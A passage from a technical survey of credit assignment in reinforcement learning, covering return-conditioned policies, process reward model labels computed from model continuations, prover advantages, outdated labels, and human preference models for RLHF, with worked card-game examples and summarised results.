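|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.2 or 0.8 (the paper gives both) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
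| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million steps did not improve return conditioning, but it brought ESPER's results closer to its targets. ESPER has to learn how the environment behaves, so it may fail where that behavior is hard to predict. Its training is also sensitive to settings because the two goals in the first step conflict.

More recent work has mostly addressed other weaknesses. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, reset the target at every step to the highest return that any recorded episode achieved from the current state. In the example above, the target in room C would be success even if the model had come from A. They prove that this does at least as well as the standard method when there are no chance events. But it doesn't correct for luck, since the highest recorded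 return in the gamble is still 2.

*Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) studies long episodes in which the model's own actions gradually produce histories unlike any in its training data. In its method, the model proposes actions from shorter and longer parts of its history. The method discards the parts that have recently led to poor predictions of the next state, then picks the remaining action with the highest learned value. In one maze, this cut the longest run of poor predictions to about an eighth of its length. The paper also lists several other Decision Transformer variants that add learned values, which the original design was meant to do without.

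### Correcting the credit for a new policy

If the new policy differs from the collector only in the choice being scored, the action values stay the same and the developer only has to recalculate the state value.

If later choices differ too, the developer can use importance weights. Consider a new player who tosses a coin for the first card and then always plays diamonds. Each recorded game that ends in two diamonds gets a weight of 4, and the rest get 0. Of 800 recorded games, 100 have a diamond first and then two more diamonds, and all of these are wins. Another 100 have a heart first and then two diamonds, and half of these are wins. After weighting, 400 of 600 wins start with a diamond, so h is 2/3 and the advantage of a first diamond is +1/4, the correct value for this player. As before, the weights become very noisy in long episodes.

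| Method | Information needed when later choices change |
|---|---|
| Hindsight credit assignment | The collector's probabilities for later choices, records that include the new policy's choices, and a new estimate of h |
| Counterfactual credit assignment | The same probabilities and records, and a new check that the hindsight information doesn't reveal the action |
| Hindsight-DICE | New episodes from the new policy, or the same weights applied to all its extra networks |
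| Return conditioning | The same weights, plus the average return of each action, including failures |
| ESPER | Nothing more if the new policy repeats one recorded way of playing throughout; otherwise, a way to estimate the returns of new combinations |

Return conditioning is the hardest to correct because weights that adjust for later choices don't remove the effect of luck. A model asked for a return of 2 will still gamble. To correct for luck, the developer has to average over all the gambles, including those that returned nothing, which gives 0.4. This average is an action value, so the developer could choose the action with the highest value. Another option is to retrain the model repeatedly on its own successes, as described earlier.

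None of these corrections works if a hidden confounder influenced the records, for example if collectors gambled only when they had a tip that the gamble would succeed.

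## Step rewards computed from a model's continuations

Process reward models (PRMs) learn from solutions in which every step has a label. People can provide these labels, but the work is slow and expensive, so developers often compute them instead. They cut a solution off after a step, have a language model finish it several times, and count how often the final answer is right. The count depends on both the quality of the step and how well that model continues from it, so it may be the wrong score for a model that would continue differently.

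### How developers compute step labels

The method needs problems with known answers. A developer takes a written solution, splits it into steps, and does the following for each step:

1. Give a model the problem and the solution up to and including that step.
2. Sample K continuations, each ending in a final answer.
3. Check each final answer against the known one.
4. Convert the results into a label.

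There are two common kinds of label:

soft label = number of correct continuations / K

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation is correct, and 0 otherwise

If six of eight continuations are correct, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. The developer then trains a PRM to predict the labels from the text, so that the PRM can score new steps without continuations.

Let μ be the completing policy, the model that writes the continuations. If s is the problem with the earlier steps and a is the step in question, the average soft label is the action value under μ:

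E[soft label] = P(correct final answer | s, a, μ writes the rest) = Q^μ(s, a)

The hard label depends on the same value:

P(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − Q^μ(s, a))^K

The model that writes the continuations has the same role as the coin-tossers in the card game. If a different model writes them, the same step can get a different label.

### Correct steps and recoverable steps

Many developers want a PRM to detect mistakes, but a wrong step can still lead to a right answer. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, give an example with the equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49, whose solution is x = 1, y = 7. One attempt wrongly states that they imply 10x + 9y = 25. A very capable model continuing from there writes that the earlier line seems incorrect, starts again and gets the right answer. A weaker model uses the false equation and ends with x = 3, y = −1. The same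 wrong step therefore gets a high label from the capable model and a low one from the weaker model.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls a high label for a wrong step a false positive. A false negative is a low label for a correct step, which occurs when the model completing the solution makes a mistake later.

Taking more continuations doesn't remove both errors. Suppose a strong model repairs a certain wrong step 60% of the time and a weak one repairs it 2% of the time. After a correct step in a hard problem, the strong model succeeds 90% of the time and the weak one 5%. The hard label is then positive with these probabilities:

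| Step | Completing model | 8 continuations | 64 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Strong | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Wrong | Weak | 15% | 73% |
| Correct | Strong | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Correct | Weak | 34% | 96% |

With 64 continuations, the weak model rarely rejects the correct step but now accepts the wrong one most of the time. The strong model accepts both steps with either number of continuations.

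In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for these errors in 3,400 solutions that people had already checked. They compared where the human labels and the continuation labels from four completing models placed the first mistake. When the continuation labels placed it too early, the completing model usually had a low success rate on that problem. When labels from a capable maths model placed it too late, the model usually solved that problem easily. Ding and colleagues attribute the late placement to the model's ability to correct errors.

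### Labels from continuations, a model judge and people

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of labels while developing PRMs for Alibaba's Qwen models. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from continuations, on labels from a 72-billion-parameter model that judged each step directly, and on PRM800K, a public set of human labels. They also tried Math-Shepherd, a public set of continuation labels.

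The first test was ProcessBench, in which a PRM must find the first wrong step in a solution or accept the solution as correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a PRM that accepts everything scores zero. In the second test, the PRM chose the best of eight solutions to each problem, and only the chosen solution's final answer was graded.

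| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Finding errors (F1) | Best of eight (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the most useful for finding errors, even though they were the fewest. The judge's labels and the larger set of continuation labels covered the same solutions, so the 6-point gap between them comes from the labels alone.

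The gap was wider on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Qwen's continuation labels was too strict. It flagged an error in 46% of fully correct solutions, compared with 14% for the PRM trained on human labels. One would expect this if the completing model often failed after correct steps in hard problems. Continuation labels can also make a PRM too lenient. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd accepted 95% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 4% of the flawed ones.

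The order partly reverses for choosing among eight answers, where the PRM trained on Qwen's continuation labels did best and the one trained on human labels came third. The differences are small, and none of the four PRMs beat taking the most common answer, which was right 66.2% of the time. Still, a reversal makes sense because this test rewards predicting whether the final answer is right. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of answers by hand and found that many reached the right result through faulty steps, especially on harder problems. A PRM that correctly penalizes those steps can score lower on this test. In ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps, the PRM trained on human labels found the error in 38.2% of cases, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd found it in 3.8%.

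A developer who combines step scores into a score for the whole answer also needs a different method for each kind. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, multiplying them is reasonable. A continuation score is already an estimate of whether the whole solution will end correctly, so multiplying lowers the total for early uncertainty that later steps have resolved. Suppose one answer has step values of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, and another has 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The products are 0.45 and 0.50, so the second answer ranks higher, even though the first answer's final value of 1.0 means it is certain to be right. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score alone worked best for PRMs trained on continuations, while products and minimums worked better for the other PRMs. The table above uses products throughout, so the continuation labels did well there despite a method that doesn't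 suit them.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the continuations and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data but gave roughly the same F1 as the judge's labels on the full set. After filtering, hard labels did much better than soft ones. They reason that a step is either correct or not, so soft labels, which give many correct steps values below 1, make those steps harder to distinguish from wrong ones.

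A PRM trained on a larger filtered set scored an F1 of 73.5 at finding errors. Its best-of-eight accuracy was 67.6%, higher than that of choosing the most common answer. Of six language models that judged the steps directly, only OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, found errors better than this PRM, with an F1 of 87.9.

### Labels from seven completing models

Xie and colleagues tested how much it matters which model writes the continuations. They computed hard labels with seven models, using eight continuations per step in their main dataset, and compared them with human labels from PRM800K. They report accuracy and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

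They then tried to correct for continuations that repair a mistaken step. A 7-billion-parameter judge model checks whether each successful continuation succeeded by revising or rejecting the step being labelled. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step.

| Completing model | Accuracy | F1 | Corrected accuracy | Corrected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 1.5B | 65.5% | 69.8 | 66.9% | 73.1 |
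| Maths, 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 66.5% | 65.0 | 69.1% | 71.7 |
| Maths, 7B | 64.6% | 67.4 | 67.2% | 72.6 |
| Maths, 7B, instruction-tuned | 66.5% | 67.1 | 69.3% | 72.9 |
| General, 7B, instruction-tuned | 61.0% | 52.1 | 68.2% | 68.5 |
| General, 14B, instruction-tuned | 61.0% | 55.1 | 67.8% | 68.7 |
| General, 32B, instruction-tuned | 63.1% | 54.9 | 66.7% | 68.0 |

A larger completing model did not give better labels. The 32-billion-parameter general model agreed with the human labels less often than a maths model about a twentieth of its size. The correction raised F1 for all seven models, but by far the most for the general ones, which suggests that repaired mistakes caused much of their error. About three labels in ten still disagreed with the human ones, so repaired mistakes cannot explain all of the error.

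Xie and colleagues deal with the remaining errors during training. They train a PRM on the corrected labels, have it score every step, and replace a label with the PRM's score wherever the two differ by more than a set amount. Then they retrain and repeat. This makes the strong assumption, if many labels are still wrong, that a large disagreement usually means the label is wrong and not the PRM. Still, F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the corrected ones and 57.4 after iterative training. The practical gain was smaller for choosing among eight answers, where the final PRM reached 75.9% and taking the most common answer gave 75.8%.

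Ding and colleagues correct for a weak completing model without a judge. For steps close to the first suspected error, they use:

corrected label = min(soft label / success rate on the whole problem, 1)

Suppose a weak model solves a problem 40% of the time from the beginning and 40% of the time after a correct step. The soft label is 0.4, but the corrected label is 1. The formula helps less when the model is strong enough to repair mistakes. If a strong model solves the problem 95% of the time from the beginning and 90% after a wrong step, the wrong step still gets a corrected label of 0.95. The correction, combined with a method for choosing reliable examples, raised F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1.

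False positives can do more damage than false negatives when a developer uses a PRM to choose answers. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, analyse a model that accepts or rejects whole answers. If a share p of answers is right, and the model accepts every right answer and a share α of wrong ones, then even with unlimited answers to choose from, the chosen answer is right with probability:

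p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.2, this is 68%. If the model instead rejects half the right answers but accepts no wrong ones, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 32 answers is right and accepted, so generating more answers solves the problem.

False positives can also come from training data in which most steps are correct. Agrawal and colleagues point out that 73% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, although only 14% of its solutions are, because a flawed solution usually has many good steps before the first mistake. A PRM trained in the standard way on such data tends to approve too many steps. In their tests, one Qwen PRM correctly classified 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones.

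### Bias and variance

Researchers seem to disagree about what is wrong with continuation labels. Xie and colleagues argue that the labels depend on the completing policy when they shouldn't, and report that these labels match human labels poorly no matter how many continuations one samples. In *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude that the error comes mainly from variance, not bias.

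Sun and colleagues treat each continuation as a weighted coin toss that succeeds with probability Q^μ. The soft label is then an unbiased estimate of Q^μ, with variance:

Var(soft label) = Q^μ(1 − Q^μ) / K

With eight continuations and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.18, so a label of 0.75 or 0.25 would not be surprising. Provably, no other unbiased estimate from the same continuations has a lower variance.

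They also use the continuations from the next step. The value before a step equals the average value after it, so a weighted average of the two estimates is still unbiased and can be more precise. In a simulation, eight continuations combined this way gave an estimate about as precise as ten ordinary ones. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, a verifier trained on the combined labels scored 2.2 points higher than one trained without them when choosing among 32 answers.

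The disagreement disappears once the two goals are separate. Let correctness be 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. Then:

soft label − correctness = (soft label − Q^μ) + (Q^μ − correctness)

Sun and colleagues study the first difference, which averages zero and shrinks as K grows. Xie and colleagues study the second, which doesn't depend on K. For the wrong step that a strong model repairs 60% of the time, eight continuations give a mean squared error of 0.03 from the first difference and 0.36 from the second. With 800 continuations, the first falls to 0.0003 and the second is still 0.36. The extra continuations make the label a very accurate estimate of value but hardly improve it as a measure of correctness.

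A developer needs correctness to find errors in a proof, but needs a value to decide which unfinished solution a model should continue. In the second case, a wrong step may be worth keeping if the model will repair it.

Even then, the estimate is unbiased only for the completing policy, μ. The solution's value may be different if another model will continue it. Estimates from successive steps can be combined without bias only if μ also chooses the steps, because otherwise the value before a step is not the average value after it. If a different model wrote the solution, that model's next step may be better or worse than the one μ would usually write, which biases the combined estimate.

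### Whose continuations to use

Setlur and colleagues score a step by its progress, which is how much the step changes the probability of success. This is the advantage A^μ, where μ is the completing policy, which they call a prover. They reject correctness as the goal for training and search because, they argue, a model may need simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to finding an answer.

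Using advantages changes which steps a search explores. In one of their examples, a model can keep only two unfinished solutions at a time. One of its current solutions has a 60% chance of success, and three possible next steps change that to 55%, 50% or 70%. The other has a 30% chance, and its next steps change that to 50%, 35% or 25%. Choosing by value keeps the 70% and the 55% options, although the second of these made its solution worse. Choosing by advantage keeps the 70% option and the step that raised 30% to 50%. The search can then explore a second approach, which may turn out to be better. Setlur and colleagues combine the two measures:

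score = Q^π(s, a) + α × A^μ(s, a)

Here π is the policy in training or search, and α sets the weight on the prover's advantages.

#### Why a policy's own advantages add nothing

An obvious choice of prover is the policy itself. But then the extra term gives reinforcement learning no new direction. The standard update multiplies each step's score by the gradient of that step's log-probability, and a quantity that is the same for every action in a state has no effect on average:

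Σₐ π(a | s) × ∇log π(a | s) × V^π(s) = V^π(s) × ∇Σₐ π(a | s) = 0

The last step follows because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since A^π = Q^π − V^π, the advantage gives the same average update as the action value. Adding α × A^π to the score therefore just multiplies the update by 1 + α, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate.

This result holds on average, and finer credit can still reduce noise. In *Price the Action Chunks*, Zou, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for robots, showing that rewarding exact changes in the current policy's probability of success adds only a multiple of the gradient of overall success. Yet their method, which estimates these changes from a limited number of attempts, reached 90% success in about a third fewer training steps than a method that gave every action in an attempt the same credit.

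#### Provers that are too strong

A prover's advantages are all close to zero if it is so strong that it can solve the problem after any step, good or bad, or so weak that it fails after any step.

One way to get a range of provers is to let the policy make K attempts and keep a correct one if there is any. The value of a step under this best-of-K prover is 1 − (1 − Q^π)^K. Suppose the policy succeeds 30% of the time after a good step and 10% of the time after a bad one, and takes each half the time:

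| Attempts (K) | Value of good step | Value of bad step | Difference | Variance plus alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the policy itself) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.053 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

The last column is the sum of two terms. In their main theorem, Setlur and colleagues prove that one small update improves the policy by at least an amount proportional to this sum. The first term is the variance of the prover's advantages across the steps the policy might take, which measures how well the prover separates those steps. The second is the average product of the prover's advantages and the policy's own, which measures how well the two agree. The theorem assumes exact values and a simple type of policy. In this example, the sum is largest at K = 4, where it is about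 three times as high as for the policy itself. At K = 32, it is only a tenth as high.

A prover doesn't have to be better than the policy. It only has to separate the policy's options without ranking them too differently, and Setlur and colleagues call such a prover complementary. The card game shows what happens when the ranking is wrong. Take a policy that tosses a coin for the first card and then always plays diamonds. Its own advantages are +1/4 for a first diamond and −1/4 for a first heart. If the coin-tossers serve as the prover, their advantages are −1/8 and +1/8. The variance is 1/64 but the average product is −1/32, so the sum is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. The combined scores are:

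first diamond: 1 − α/8

first heart: 1/2 + α/8

The heart scores higher when α is above 2. Potential-based shaping would avoid this by summing the prover's advantages over the whole game, but this update credits each step with only its own advantage.

#### Results with complementary provers

Setlur and colleagues trained PRMs to predict a prover's advantages and called them process advantage verifiers. They tested these verifiers on maths problems with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and compared them with outcome reward models, which score only complete answers.

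The search experiments used best-of-four provers. Search with the verifiers was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among complete answers, and it matched that method's accuracy with 1.5 to 5 times less computation. For the 2-billion-parameter model, best-of-four provers worked better than best-of-two or best-of-32 provers. When other models served as provers, the weaker 9-billion-parameter model worked best for the 27-billion-parameter model.

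In reinforcement learning, the verifiers raised accuracy by more than 7 points over outcome rewards alone and let the smallest model reach the same accuracy with about a sixth as many samples. Earlier PRMs with computed labels had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2%. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both itself and the 9-billion-parameter model. The policies soon became better than their provers, but the fixed verifiers continued to help. The result that a policy's own advantages add nothing no longer applied to the smallest model once training had made it a different policy from its original version.

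Models trained on a strong prover's values instead of its advantages learned to restate the question repeatedly without solving it. A strong prover almost always solves the problem with or without a restatement, so the restatement has a value close to 1 but an advantage close to 0. Adding up values therefore rewards every restatement, which is the double counting described earlier.

### PRMs for reasoning models

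Developers often apply an existing PRM to a newer model. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested this with seven language models. PRMs improved the results of maths models trained to follow instructions. They did not improve, and sometimes worsened, the results of reasoning models, which write long solutions and often comment on their own progress.

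To find out why, Dontsov and colleagues studied one of the Qwen PRMs with sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into distinct features. They found that 80% of the features they analysed responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and unusual characters, rather than to the mathematics. Reasoning models also comment on their own thinking, and these comments, which are absent from ordinary solutions, make the PRM's scores unreliable.

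How the Qwen labels were prepared may contribute to this. Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first one labeled 0, because they considered steps after an error irrelevant. A PRM trained on these data therefore has few examples of solutions that go wrong and then recover, which reasoning models often produce. Labels computed from a reasoning model's continuations would also give a wrong step a higher value than the older model's did, so the old labels would be out of date even if the PRM handled the new style perfectly. No experiment here separates these explanations, though the formatting result mainly supports the one based on unfamiliar style.

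A change of subject may matter less than a change of style. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that PRMs trained on maths chose computer programs about as well as PRMs made for code, but the PRMs gave higher scores to answers with similar underlying patterns.

### Evidence from earlier versions of the same policy

A policy also changes during training, so labels from an earlier version can become outdated. Zou and colleagues studied this in robots that receive a reward only for completing a task. Their method, PRICE, takes moments from different attempts and groups those where the robot and its surroundings are in similar positions. It estimates the probability of success from each group based on how those attempts ended, and credits an action with the change in that probability. It reuses attempts from earlier rounds of training to get enough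 examples.

They divide the error in this credit into three parts:

estimated change − true change = sampling error + collection-policy mismatch + state-abstraction error

The true change is the one for the current policy in the exact situation. Sampling error comes from having few attempts. Collection-policy mismatch occurs because earlier versions of the policy finished the older attempts. State-abstraction error occurs because the grouped situations aren't identical.

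The card game illustrates the mismatch. Suppose 80% of the games come from coin-tossers and 20% from a newer player who tosses a coin for the first card and then always plays diamonds. The pooled chance of winning is 0.8 × 3/8 + 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.45 at the start, and 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.40 after a first diamond. The credit for a first diamond is the difference, −0.05, but for the newer player it should be 1 − 3/4 = +0.25. Collecting more games in the same proportions would make the pooled estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

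PRICE limits mismatch by discarding evidence from policy versions that differ too much from the current one. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities two policies give to the same actions, and adds it up over successive updates. It also ignores a credit unless the estimated change is large compared with its sampling uncertainty. A change of 0.4 needs at least 42 attempts at each of the two moments to pass this test. A single round provides only eight attempts at the same starting situation, so no credit passes without older evidence.

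On two sets of simulated tasks, the full method succeeded 98.3% of the time. Removing older evidence lowered the success rate to 94.0%, almost the same as the basic method's 93.9%, so slightly outdated evidence was much better than none. Removing the uncertainty test instead lowered it to 96.9%.

Zou and colleagues also checked the credits by restarting the robot from saved situations. In the main check, 97.5% of the retained credits had the right sign, excluding ties, but that check used one frozen policy, so there was no mismatch between policies to detect. A check during training found 94 to 96% agreement, but it had earlier versions of the policy complete their own attempts again. Neither check measures how often the credits would have been wrong for the current policy.

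### Outdated majority-vote labels

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured the effect of outdated labels directly, though for whole answers and not for steps. They studied training without known answers, in which a model writes 16 answers to each problem and gets a reward for those that match the most common one. After 20 training steps, they labelled the model's answers in two ways, with its own current majority answer and with the majority answer of the original model. They then compared the resulting updates with the update from the true answers:

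| | Current model's labels | Original model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a correct majority answer | 35% | 33% |
| Share of the true update delivered | 98% | 63% |
| Size of the sideways part, relative to the true update | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The original model's labels were almost as accurate as the current ones, but they produced much less of the useful update. The resulting update also pointed about 25° away from the true direction, compared with 14° for the current labels. These figures describe a single update, and Wilson and colleagues didn't train a model on the outdated labels to see the final result.

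Another of their experiments helps explain why accuracy is a poor guide. They changed about 20% of the true rewards at random, and the average update still pointed in the right direction because errors on different problems cancelled out. When they instead changed the same share according to the length of the answer, the errors all pushed the model the same way, and the cosine between the average update and the true one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction.

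Errors in continuation labels may often be of the second, more harmful type. If the completing model can't finish a certain kind of argument, the steps that begin it will get low labels in every problem where they appear. A larger batch of problems would not cancel that error, and the policy would learn to avoid such arguments even if it could have finished them.

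## What human raters assume will happen next

A developer who computes step labels can choose which model finishes each solution, but a person comparing two unfinished pieces of behaviour has to imagine how each would continue. Suppose a rater watches two short clips of a fast-moving car. The first clip ends just before the car hits a brick wall. In the second, the car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, yet most people would probably prefer its clip because they expect the first car to crash.

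This example comes from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), which compares two accounts of how people make such choices.

### Partial return and regret

A preference model gives the probability that a person prefers one fragment of behaviour, σ₁, to another of the same length, σ₂. The most common model assumes that people add up the rewards inside each fragment. This total is the partial return:

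P(σ₁ preferred) = logistic(Σr in σ₁ − Σr in σ₂)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns a difference x into a probability. Equal totals give 50%, and a large difference gives a probability close to 0 or 1.

Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far the choices in a fragment fall short of the best possible ones. This shortfall is the regret:

regret(σ) = Σ[V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)] = −ΣA\*(sₜ, aₜ)

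P(σ₁ preferred) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

The star means that an optimal policy acts from then on. If every action has a fixed result, the intermediate state values cancel, which leaves:

regret(σ) = V\*(start) − (Σr + V\*(end))

Regret therefore includes the partial return, but it also counts how much the agent's prospects improved or worsened between the start and the end.

Suppose an agent loses one point for each step it takes until it reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that raters will choose each equally often. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that raters will choose the steps towards the goal 98% of the time. In chess, where the only reward comes at the end, the partial return of a typical fragment is zero whether it contains a brilliant move or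 a blunder.

The models also treat luck differently. Partial return favours buying a lottery ticket that happens to win, while regret counts the purchase as a bad decision whatever the result. Suppose a gamble wins a prize half the time and loses 10 points otherwise, and a safe option scores zero. A perfectly consistent rater who compares outcomes ranks winning above the safe option and losing below it, whether the prize is 9 points or 11. A developer therefore can't learn from these rankings whether the gamble is worth taking, which it is only if the prize is more than 10 points. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of regret-based preferences always identifies the best policies, whereas partial-return preferences may not.

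### Which model fits people's choices

To compare the models with real choices, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses one or two for most moves. The workers played the game themselves and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short fragments of play. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

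| Preference model | Prediction error (log loss) | Equivalent average probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Even guess | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Neither model predicts individual choices well, but the regret model does better. Within each group of pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the fragment whose state value had improved more from start to end, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. The rewards inside the fragments can't explain this preference.

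The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. Fitting the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than fitting the other model when there were roughly 20 to 90 preferences, but both always led to one when there were about 180 or more.

These results show that people consider what will happen after a fragment ends, but not exactly what they expect. The researchers tested only the values of an optimal policy, in a game they had designed to make the best route hard to work out from most positions. Participants may have imagined a driver who was competent but not optimal.

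The way a developer asks for preferences can also change them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to move people towards one model or the other without changing their goals:

| Change | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each fragment's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
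| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Teach it in one game and test it in another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Change only the question | 9 | Significant but small | Not significant |

In the last experiment, one group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The shifts towards regret may be missing partly because people already leaned that way without help. In the new game, untrained people followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return.

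### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Developers usually fit the partial-return model, whatever the raters had in mind. They look for a function g that best explains the choices:

P(σ₁ preferred) = logistic(Σg in σ₁ − Σg in σ₂)

They then use g as a reward, but if the raters judged by regret, the function that fits their choices is the optimal advantage, A\*. Knox and colleagues worked out the consequences in their 2023 paper.

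The mistake does little harm when A\* is exact. Adding up the scores preserves the best policies, as the shaping theorem implies, and speeds up learning because each score shows immediately whether an action was good. In tests on 100 small problems, a standard algorithm learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 simulated preferences than from the true reward.

A fitted function has errors, however, and if every score is too high by the same amount, the excess cancels in any comparison between two fragments of equal length, so it can't be detected from the raters' preferences. In the game where the agent loses a point for each step, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. If the learned scores are all 1.5 too high, they become +1.5 and −0.5. An agent that takes the action with the highest score still walks to the goal, but one that maximizes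 the total score never finishes, because it gains a point every time it steps forward and back.

In general, an agent that maximizes the undiscounted sum of rewards will never end the episode if some loop back to the same state has a positive total reward. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always try to end the episode, even in a task where it should keep going.

Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds, with simulated raters who followed regret. Taking the highest score and adding up the scores performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the total score of the best loop correctly predicted which method would do better.

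One remedy is to subtract the highest score in each state from every score in that state, so that the best action always scores zero. This removed the difference between the two uses in all 90 grid worlds. But Knox and colleagues don't recommend it, because it could change the best policy if the raters actually judged by partial return. They prefer to include fragments that run past the end of an episode, where nothing happens and every step has a reward of zero. Comparing these with ordinary fragments helps set the overall level of the scores, though in their tests it didn't bring the highest scores all the way to zero.

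### What this means for language models

When people rate chatbot answers, each fragment is usually a single answer. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly, without adding the scores of later answers. If the score were a true reward, this would be the same as setting γ to 0, and the chatbot would ignore the rest of the conversation.

Knox and colleagues offer an interpretation that makes sense of this practice without changing the code. If raters judge by regret, the score is an answer's optimal advantage, which already accounts for the rest of the conversation. Choosing the highest-scoring answer is then correct, and γ no longer matters.

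In this account, an action is a whole answer, because the user responds only once the answer is complete. A training algorithm may still treat each token as a smaller decision and receive the score after the last one.

Knox and colleagues didn't test this interpretation on language models. It holds only if raters judge each answer as if an ideal assistant would handle the rest of the conversation with a realistic user. The scores must also be accurate, which is harder to achieve for answers unlike the ones people rated.

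### Raters who expect imperfect behaviour

The regret model assumes that raters expect perfect play after a fragment ends. In Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, the model allows for any expectation. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) It replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy that the rater believes the agent will follow:

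P(σ₁ preferred) = logistic(α × [ΣA^belief in σ₁ − ΣA^belief in σ₂])

The number α measures how consistently the rater picks the better fragment.

Applying this formula to the three cards game is an inference, not a published result. Suppose two raters both want the player to win, and each compares a first diamond with a first heart. Neither card has earned reward yet, so partial return predicts that each rater picks either card 50% of the time. A rater who expects coin-tosses for the remaining cards assigns the diamond an advantage of −1/8 and the heart +1/8. A rater who expects competent play assigns the diamond 0 and the heart −1/2. With α = 10, the rater who expects coin-tosses picks the heart 92% of the time, and the one who expects competent play picks the diamond 99% of the time.

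A reward fitted to these choices therefore reflects both the game and the future that the rater imagined. The imagined player affects the reward as the collecting policy did in earlier sections, except that nobody recorded it. A policy that takes the higher-scoring opening can lose games whether the rater was too pessimistic or too optimistic. With the pessimistic rater's scores, a policy that plays later cards perfectly would open with a heart and win half its games when it could win all of them. With the optimistic rater's scores, a policy that tosses coins would open with a diamond and win only a quarter of its games, although a heart would have won half.

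Dandekar and colleagues make a similar point with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver, so a rater who assumes perfect driving will recommend it, but a car that drives less well may go over the edge. They argue that raters should judge actions by what the agent will be able to do after training, not by what a perfect agent would do.

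They also limit how much a wrong belief can cost. If a rater's estimate of one action value differs by δ from the ideal belief, the trained policy's return falls by at most:

δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, this is 10 points. The result assumes perfectly consistent preferences and a policy that can learn each state separately. The actual loss is smaller if the policy rarely visits the state in question.

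In a simulated test, an agent crossed a seven-by-seven grid with two cliff squares. It made a random move some of the time, and the simulated rater assumed a rate of random moves that could be right or wrong. The table gives the average return after training, with the best result for each agent in bold:

| Rate the rater assumed | Agent never random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
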